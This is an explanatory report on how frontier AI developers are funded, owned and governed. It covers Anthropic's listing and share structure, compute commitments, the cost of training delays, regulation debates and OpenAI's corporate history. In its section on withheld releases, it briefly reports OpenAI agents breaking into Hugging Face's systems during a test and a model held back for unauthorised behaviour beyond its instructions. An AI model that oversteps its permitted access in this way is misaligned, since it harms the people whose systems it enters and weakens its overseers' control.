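# Profit-driven and defence-driven AI development, and who controls frontier AI projects

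## Who pays for, owns and controls the leading AI projects?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which answer questions, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Training one takes a vast number of specialised chips, data centres to house them and a great deal of electricity, so few organisations attempt it. Any public or private organisation that does is a frontier project.

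Universities built most of the landmark machine-learning systems until about 2014, but companies now build nearly all of them. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry in its 2025 edition, up from 60% for 2023. The 2026 edition puts industry's share for 2025 above 90%. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", and industry's share of frontier models is probably higher.

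Most of these companies are commercial developers, which train AI mainly to earn revenue and a return for investors. Armed forces are customers and sometimes also defence funders, meaning armed forces, defence ministries or related agencies that pay developers to build or supply AI.

People who argue about who should be in charge of all this often run four things together:

- **Funding** is supplying the money that a project spends. Investors, lenders and paying customers all do it.
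- **Ownership** is a legal claim on a project's profits and assets, usually through shares.
- **Control** is the power to decide what a project trains, releases, sells or stops.
- **Use** is putting the finished model to work, for a purpose the user chooses, within whatever terms the developer has set.

Different parties can fund, own and control a frontier AI project, whereas the same people usually do all three in a small family firm.

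### Anthropic as an example

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its arrangements in unusual detail.

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, another $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and promised up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Google has also invested billions. Much of this money took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon would have 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership, so part of its money is still a loan and gives it no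 shares.

People can also own part of a company without funding it. For example, someone who buys an Anthropic share from an earlier holder on the stock exchange pays that holder rather than the company.

Neither Anthropic's corporate investors nor its public shareholders control the company. Amazon and Google hold a class of stock with no votes except where the law requires them. The public can buy Class A shares, which do have votes, but their holders ["generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter"], according to the prospectus, quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Control rests with the holders of two single shares, neither of which carries economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake,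 holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

The seven founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million for each of them, so together they own roughly an eighth of the company. Yet they hold just over half of the general vote, and the trust elects most of the directors without owning any of the company.

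Users are a fourth group: businesses, programmers, private subscribers and, from 2025, the Pentagon (the US defence ministry, which has called itself the Department of War since that year). The Pentagon held no shares or board seat, but in 2026 it clashed with Anthropic over how it could use Claude and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds. A federal court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a vendor's timeline of public documents.

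The four groups overlap. Google lends money to Anthropic, owns part of it, supplies it with computing and competes with it directly. Formal control also has practical limits. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The trust's directors could vote to stop training new models, but Anthropic would still have to pay unless the contracts let it out.

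### Two poles, with most projects in between

Projects can be placed on a scale from profit-driven to defence-driven. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was at the defence-driven end because a government chose the goal, paid for everything and took the whole output. A company that sold only to civilians would be at the other end. The large American AI developers fall in between, since they earn most of their money from businesses and consumers but also sell to armed forces.

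On the public record, defence contracts are small compared with the leading AI companies' revenue. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That ceiling is about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. But revenue is a poor guide to influence, because a government can also legislate, withhold permits or blacklist a supplier, which ordinary customers cannot do.

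A company can also do both defence and commercial work. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, launches military satellites and sells chatbot subscriptions.

The table describes the situation in late 2026. Where the latest reliable figure is older, the cell includes its date. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

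| Project | Legal form | Main owners | Who holds the decisive votes | Known defence customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, unlisted | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26% (October 2025, before later fundraising); staff and other investors | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, which appoints the directors | Pentagon, including classified networks (agreement of February 2026) |
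| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed in November 2026 | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, founders about an eighth; staff, funds and the public | Trust elects four of seven directors; founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote | Pentagon from 2025; in dispute since early 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of the votes (2025) | Pentagon (Gemini on its GenAI.mil platform since December 2025) |
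| Meta | Listed company | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg under 15% | Zuckerberg, with more than half of the votes | US defence agencies (Llama models, since November 2024); partnership with the arms maker Anduril |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Musk, earlier investors and the public | Musk, through shares with extra votes | Pentagon (contract of July 2025) |
| Mistral | Private French company | Founders, venture funds, and the chip-equipment maker ASML with about 11% (September 2025) | Split of votes not public | French armed forces ministry (agreement of January 2026) |
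| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Founder Liang Wenfeng, mostly through entities tied to his hedge fund (2025) | Liang (2025) | None confirmed; US officials allege that it helps China's military |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Dispersed public shareholders | Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers that nominates most directors | None confirmed; Alibaba denies a US allegation of November 2025 |

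In the two Chinese rows, the shares and votes don't show most of the ways the Chinese state can direct a company, and a lack of listed defence customers may only mean that nobody has published the contracts.

In almost all the American rows, control is not proportional to ownership. This is partly because of how technology companies now go public. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement goes further than most because the founders' 50.1% does not depend on how much stock they keep. According to Lichtenberg, they could give away 98% of their shares and still hold that 50.1%.

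Anthropic is the only one of the two best-known AI start-ups to have listed. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls that a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The first trades were 34% above the offer price of $83, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares these investors bought do not carry enough votes to outvote those who control the company.

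OpenAI remains private. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference on 4 November that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027* (2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of that year. OpenAI wants up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more that it hoped for in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributes the cut to weaker demand than the company expected.

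### How private and military money compare

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count the Financial Times made after first-quarter earnings, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of the growth in spending is on data centres and chips for AI. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans, so $725 billion is now a low estimate.

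The nearest military counterpart is in the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). The request has no single line for "AI and autonomy", so the ratio depends a good deal on which line one picks.

The most quoted figure is $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and buys drones and the software that coordinates them. The office received $225.9 million the year before, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests that this is the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The four companies' spending is about 13 times the $54.6 billion figure.

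The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion under a broader heading, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", which lowers the ratio to about 7 to 1. Using a much narrower line, $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", raises it to about 170 to 1. The narrow line is arguably the fairest of the three comparisons for showing who pays for the computing behind large AI models.

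None of these ratios compares equivalent spending. The corporate total includes warehouses, and cloud computing for customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The $54.6 billion also covers a lot besides AI. DefenseScoop's *DOD plans largest ever investment drones anti drone weapons* (2026) covers a briefing in which Jules Hurst, the official acting as the Pentagon's comptroller, described $53.6 billion of spending as being for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* adds that the money spans procurement, research, training and upkeep. Much of it will buy aircraft and boats. Even if we counted only half of the corporate total and all of the $54.6 billion, the corporate figure would still be more than six times as large.

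The military figure is also a request, and its approval is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the base budget. The rest is in a $350 billion package of one-time money that requires a separate act of Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would move nearly $69 billion of that package into regular funding, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. About $281 billion would still need approval by another route.

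It would be a mistake to conclude that the US government could not afford to compete. The whole Pentagon request is $1.45 trillion, twice what the four companies plan to invest. The government spends that money on pay, ships, missiles and aircraft, and leaves the cost of general-purpose AI to private investors. It could choose otherwise. (China publishes a total for defence but no comparable figure for military AI, so nobody outside can do the same sum there.)

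### Does any government train a frontier model itself?

No public evidence shows a government running one of the leading AI projects. Some public bodies train large models. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model, in 2025, and a research institute belonging to the government of Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon series. These are serious projects, but their models are well behind the best commercial ones. A secret programme is possible but unlikely, because it would need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide.

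The Pentagon's $4.2 billion infrastructure line, which had no funding in either of the two previous years, is the closest thing to a hint of change in the United States. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* takes "sovereign" to mean data centres that the government owns outright, so that the armed forces don't have to rely on commercial cloud companies. That is the site's interpretation, and the budget document does not name the agency that would run the programme or break down the sum. The amount is also small for the purpose. Anthropic alone owes $69.8 billion on its purchases and leases within twelve months, over sixteen times as much. Data centres built on that budget would be better suited to running models bought from companies than to training rival models.

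## How does the pursuit of profit shape which AI is built and when it is released?

Commercial developers decide what to train, whom to sell it to and when to release it, and their finances influence each decision. They generally order computing power (compute) years ahead, so they have to pay for it whether or not a new model is ready. Customers want the newest model and can leave quickly, so revenue depends on frequent releases. Both make delay expensive. The harm that a hasty release might do would fall largely on outsiders, and the company pays nothing for it unless somebody can make it pay.

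### Buying compute years ahead

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, because it had to describe its contracts in order to list its shares. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries its report. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. It had promised $111.1 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $31.4 billion to Microsoft by May 2033, and it had $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. If Anthropic uses less than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and the Amazon contract has similar terms. (Contracts like this are called take-or-pay.)

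These four commitments total $413.7 billion. This is about 80% of all the commitments, matching the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Most of the rest was a deal with xAI for up to $84.5 billion, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

Some reports, including The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), mistakenly give the $518 billion as spending for the coming year, when the contracts run well into the 2030s. Later totals are higher, both because they include different things and because Anthropic kept signing new deals. Fortune counted $542 billion to $567 billion in the public filing of October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, and the figure at the time of the listing was about $895 billion.

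Developers order computing capacity early because data centres take a long time to build, and a developer that orders too little has to turn customers away. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its compute. But a developer that orders a lot must then increase its revenue to cover the bills. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year.

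Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new model releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers had no long-term contract, so they were free to leave.

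OpenAI is under similar pressure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, cites reports that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below target, and that it expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026.

### What does a six-week delay cost?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, and it usually takes more computing than any other step.

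Spreading the compute bill evenly over time gives a rough cost for six weeks, but the result depends heavily on which bill is used. The table's fourth row uses the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes on purchases and leases within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's report on the listing.

| Bill, spread evenly | Per week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All $518 billion, over ten years | $1.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
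| The non-cancellable 80% (about $414 billion), over ten years | $0.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Compute spending in the first half of 2026 ($8.95 billion) | $0.3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Payments due within twelve months ($69.8 billion) | $1.3 billion | $8.1 billion |
| The five largest deals after delivery ($103 billion a year) | $2.0 billion | $11.9 billion |

The ten-year average is convenient but not very realistic, because the contracts have different lengths and the capacity arrives in stages. The fourth row probably fits the winter of 2026 best, although it includes some things besides compute.

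These sums show why a developer would hate to stop everything, but they are a poor measure of what it cost Anthropic to delay one training run. Anthropic owes the money anyway, and it can use the machines to serve customers who are already waiting or to do other research. Amodei acknowledges in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research went on and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

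The main cost of the delay is that the company starts earning revenue from its next model later. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. If new models produced all of this growth and it would have continued at the same rate, delaying all of it by six weeks would make revenue at any given time about 16% lower than on the original schedule. In a quarter the size of the third, that is roughly $2.7 billion. This is probably an overestimate, since older models also keep attracting new customers.

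A delay also sets a developer back against its competitors, which is harder to measure in dollars. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A developer with a two-month lead would lose most of it.

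### Harm to outsiders

Frontier AI could produce very large externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which risks it will guard against, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. Even with the $81.3 billion it raised in November, it couldn't pay for damage on that scale out of its cash.

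If an AI company caused more harm than it could pay for, its shareholders wouldn't have to make up the difference, because limited liability means that they can lose no more than they invested. According to an essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams, limited liability is usually justified on the grounds that insurance, regulation or compensation funds take care of the harm companies do to others. The essay's objection is that every tool for compensating victims depends on somebody being able to pay afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population.

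Developers still have financial reasons to prevent accidents. Investors have valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, so its owners would lose a great deal if a disaster ruined the company. Courts can also make a careless company pay, and Anthropic warned investors that its models could expose it to immense liabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. But lawsuits work best when the victim can trace the harm to one company, so they work badly for harms such as a small rise in the risk of catastrophe, or a crime that somebody commits with a stolen model years later. Commercial incentives are most likely to neglect these harms, and formal models of racing suggest that competition makes the neglect worse.

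### Which products does this favour?

The pursuit of profit favours AI that does coding and office work, because an employer can see fairly quickly whether a program runs and already knows what a programmer costs. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora to free computing capacity for its next large model and other priorities. At the time, it was trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Selling to businesses has also become very profitable, excluding research costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

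Profit is one reason developers favour code, but they also use coding models to build their next models. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its own systems, so the company would want a good coding model even if nobody else bought one.

The economics of consumer assistants are different because many people use them without paying. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", the company's highest level of internal urgency, to improve ChatGPT. According to the memo, which Jacobs describes in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, OpenAI would work on personalisation, speed and the range of questions the chatbot could answer, and would delay advertising, a personal assistant, and agents for health and shopping. The company was also trying to balance safety concerns against making ChatGPT more engaging, after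 some users complained that GPT-5 was cold.

A year later, in a memo of 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that near-term revenue was now the company's "north star". He called measures such as weekly users "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". Advertising is one such step, and it gives a developer a reason to keep people talking whether or not the conversation benefits them. Neither memo is evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations, but the incentive to do so grows with the advertising business.

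Brockman also told staff to plan around six months rather than two years. He made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for staying at the frontier of reasoning models, so the guidance favours quick returns without ruling out other work.

### Which work goes short?

A company that publishes a better way to make models safe pays the whole cost of the research but gets only part of the benefit, since its rivals can copy the method. One would therefore expect companies to do too little of this research, and the available numbers are compatible with that. Anthropic said that safety took 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express. In its draft prospectus, the company acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people, and that the returns are unclear.

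If that week was typical, safety research used about $360 million of compute in the first half of the year, out of at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use. It's hard to say whether that is too little, because nobody knows the right share and a good safety experiment may need far fewer chips than a training run.

Companies may also profit from making AI safer. Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This seems right for the kinds of safety a customer notices, such as whether a bank's AI agent follows instructions. But the bank gains little from research on preventing a stranger from building a biological weapon, so the argument covers only part of the problem. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI asks frontier developers to agree on safety principles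 and share their safety research, which suggests that it doesn't expect the market to produce enough sharing by itself.

People who can't pay are the other group one would expect to lose out, probably most on products that somebody would have to design specially for them, such as a tool for diagnosing a disease that is common only in poor countries. There is little direct evidence of this gap, as one might expect for products that nobody built. Ordinary chatbots do reach a lot of people with little money, since OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. Free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, or about 7% of its compute bill, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Because Anthropic is short of compute, every free user takes capacity that a paying customer would have bought, though free access is worth something to the company as marketing.

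### Promises to wait

If delay costs this much, companies should be tempted to weaken their promises to wait, and at least two have done so. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that unilateral pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

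There is a safety argument for this change as well as a commercial one. If a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may end up with the careless company's model. But the new condition is hard to meet in an industry where leads last a few months, so Anthropic can now continue in most of the situations where the old pledge would have mattered.

OpenAI made a similar move earlier. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews called the clause a "subtle but important shift".

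### Releases that companies withheld in 2026

There is also evidence that profit does not always decide when a model is released. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that it showed the potential for disruption of the financial sector and critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations instead of putting it on general sale. Amodei later wrote that his company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

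The danger in that case was mostly to third parties, so the decision is hard to explain as ordinary concern for product quality. It was a sacrifice, though it may have been a smaller one than it looks, because a company with too little compute could sell the same capacity to users of its other models.

OpenAI slowed model development after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a temporary slowdown in scaling, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on models OpenAI meant to release. The company says on its site that the new security standards brought ["great cost and delays to frontier research"]. Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production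 engineering projects for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was partly a commercial decision, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

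Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay of 30 November was not prompted by an incident. Amodei said the time would go into protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and into alignment, or making a model behave as people intend. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier in research to make later models more capable.

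Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day. Judging by the summary in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they announced no new delay. They recalled the September pause, said it had been a real competitive disadvantage, and proposed shared limits on how far AI should outstrip people. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Brockman's memo about revenue went out three days later. The memo doesn't contradict the essay, since a company can pursue revenue within limits, but much would depend on where those limits are set and who enforces them.

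Outsiders can't verify that Anthropic delayed for six weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But it concludes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

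Anthropic kept selling its existing products throughout. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. It is giving up some sales by holding back some newer models until detection of misuse improves, but it has kept most of its business running.

Investors did not seem to penalize Anthropic for delaying the training of its latest model. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Not all of that rise was a response to the announcement, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day and index funds had to buy it.

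Developers have accepted delays of weeks or months despite commercial pressure, mostly when they had other models to sell. None of these cases tests whether a company would give up its place at the frontier for a year. Not all rivals slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

### Do calls for regulation protect the incumbents?

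Both companies say that voluntary delays aren't enough and that the law should bind everyone. Critics see a commercial motive. An industry can bend regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, which is known as regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

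Others have repeated the charge since. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, responded to the November essay by arguing that regulation made for companies with large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports both points. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposals as an attempt to create "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

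Amodei replied to Sacks that the California law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His recent proposals also reject two things that an incumbent seeking protection would normally want. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as opposing a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and as saying that compliance should not shield AI companies from lawsuits.

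The effect on competition depends on the rule. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. That would slow the leaders and give followers time to catch up. Compulsory testing has a fixed cost, which is harder on small companies, but anyone who trains a frontier model already spends billions of dollars on compute, so the cost of testing is unlikely to keep competitors out. The objection that regulation limits competition would be much stronger against rules that covered small developers or people who adapt existing models.

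The concern about self-interest also has some force when companies propose how to measure AI capabilities. OpenAI proposes to base capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and argues that shared standards would stop cautious developers from falling behind. That may be good policy, but it is plainly in OpenAI's interest too. A sponsor's interest in a rule is a reason to have someone else check the details, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

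If the companies are left to slow development themselves, they may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals to restrict output. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman thinks companies can start on safety assurance without waiting for an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

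### Should frontier developers be allowed to list?

The Common Dreams essay, written before Anthropic's debut, argues that Congress should stop frontier developers from selling shares to the public until a public authority can evaluate their models and halt a deployment. Take-or-pay contracts already make a pause expensive. Quarterly guidance to shareholders would add to the pressure not to pause, and once pension funds and index funds hold the shares, millions of households would have a financial interest in opposing any slowdown. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, can delay an offering but cannot block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

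The author therefore wants frontier AI companies to need a federal licence before they can list on the stock market. The licence would require independent evaluation, insurance, and a power to pause training or deployment that no compute contract could override. Companies that have already listed, such as Alphabet and Meta, would also need a licence for their frontier work.

Brockman's memo is fairly direct evidence of commercial pressure. "We're going to become a public company," he wrote, "which means we'll have increasing scrutiny on our business metrics." The listing was still months away, but it was already part of his case for putting revenue first.

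The first argument for listing a company on the stock market is that it must disclose more to the public. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's contracts, margins and internal competition for compute comes from its prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements. But Anthropic redacted an aggregate figure for its committed spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Warning shareholders about a risk also doesn't help people who bear it without owning shares.

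Investors who expect lawsuits or a disaster can sell their shares, which can also impose some discipline on a listed developer. A listing can also make a developer less dependent on a few powerful backers. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute while building rival models, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. The $81.3 billion it raised is more than it must pay for all its purchases and leases in the next twelve months, which in principle makes a pause easier to afford.

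A ban on listings would not remove investor pressure, because private developers have investors too. OpenAI is unlisted but still needs its investors because it is burning through cash. A ban would also give the government another way to pressure developers. The Common Dreams author worries about this and says no administration should use the licence to extract favours, including unrestricted military access to AI models. Most of the proposal's benefit comes from the power to order a pause despite the compute contracts, and Congress could create that power without restricting who may sell shares.

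## Can a company's charter or ownership structure restrain the pursuit of profit?

Founders can also try to limit commercial pressure through a company's charter and the kinds of shares it issues. Frontier projects have used five devices, often in combination.

| Device | How it works | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | A non-profit with no shareholders appoints the company's directors | The non-profit's board; the state attorney general | The non-profit's board, if the attorney general does not object |
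| Capped returns | Investors can earn only a set multiple of what they put in, and the non-profit gets the rest | The non-profit, under its contracts with investors | The company, the non-profit and the investors, by agreement |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a public purpose against returns | Shareholders with a minimum holding | The board together with a majority of the votes |
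| Trust that elects directors | Trustees with no financial stake choose some or all of the board | The trustees, and anyone the trust agreement names | Whoever the charter and trust agreement name |
| Founder shares with extra votes | Founders can outvote investors who own more of the company | The founders | Mostly the founders, unless the charter sets an end date |

The last two columns matter most, because a rule does little if nobody outside the company can enforce it or if the people it binds can repeal it.

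### OpenAI's first two structures

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Donors gave it roughly $130 million over the following years, far too little to train large models, and as a non-profit it had no shares to sell. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes evidence from OpenAI's lawyers that Musk, a co-founder and early donor, agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm with major investors.

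OpenAI created that arm in 2019 as a partnership controlled by the non-profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Somebody who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after collecting $1 billion. Until then, investors gained from extra profit just as they would in an ordinary company, so the cap did little to discourage the pursuit of profit and mostly determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extremely profitable.

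The non-profit's power over the board and management was a stronger restraint, at least formally. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire the company's employees, and within days more than 700 of about 770 had threatened to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

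The directors could legally have refused to back down, but they would probably have ended up governing an organisation with hardly any staff. So the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board much less power when the employees and the main investor can take the business elsewhere.

The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that it followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had pointed to a specific danger or explained its decision.

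### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer have control. In 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank reserved the right to cut a $40 billion financing to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

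It gave up the second part of this plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can sue if directors transfer charitable assets for less than they are worth.

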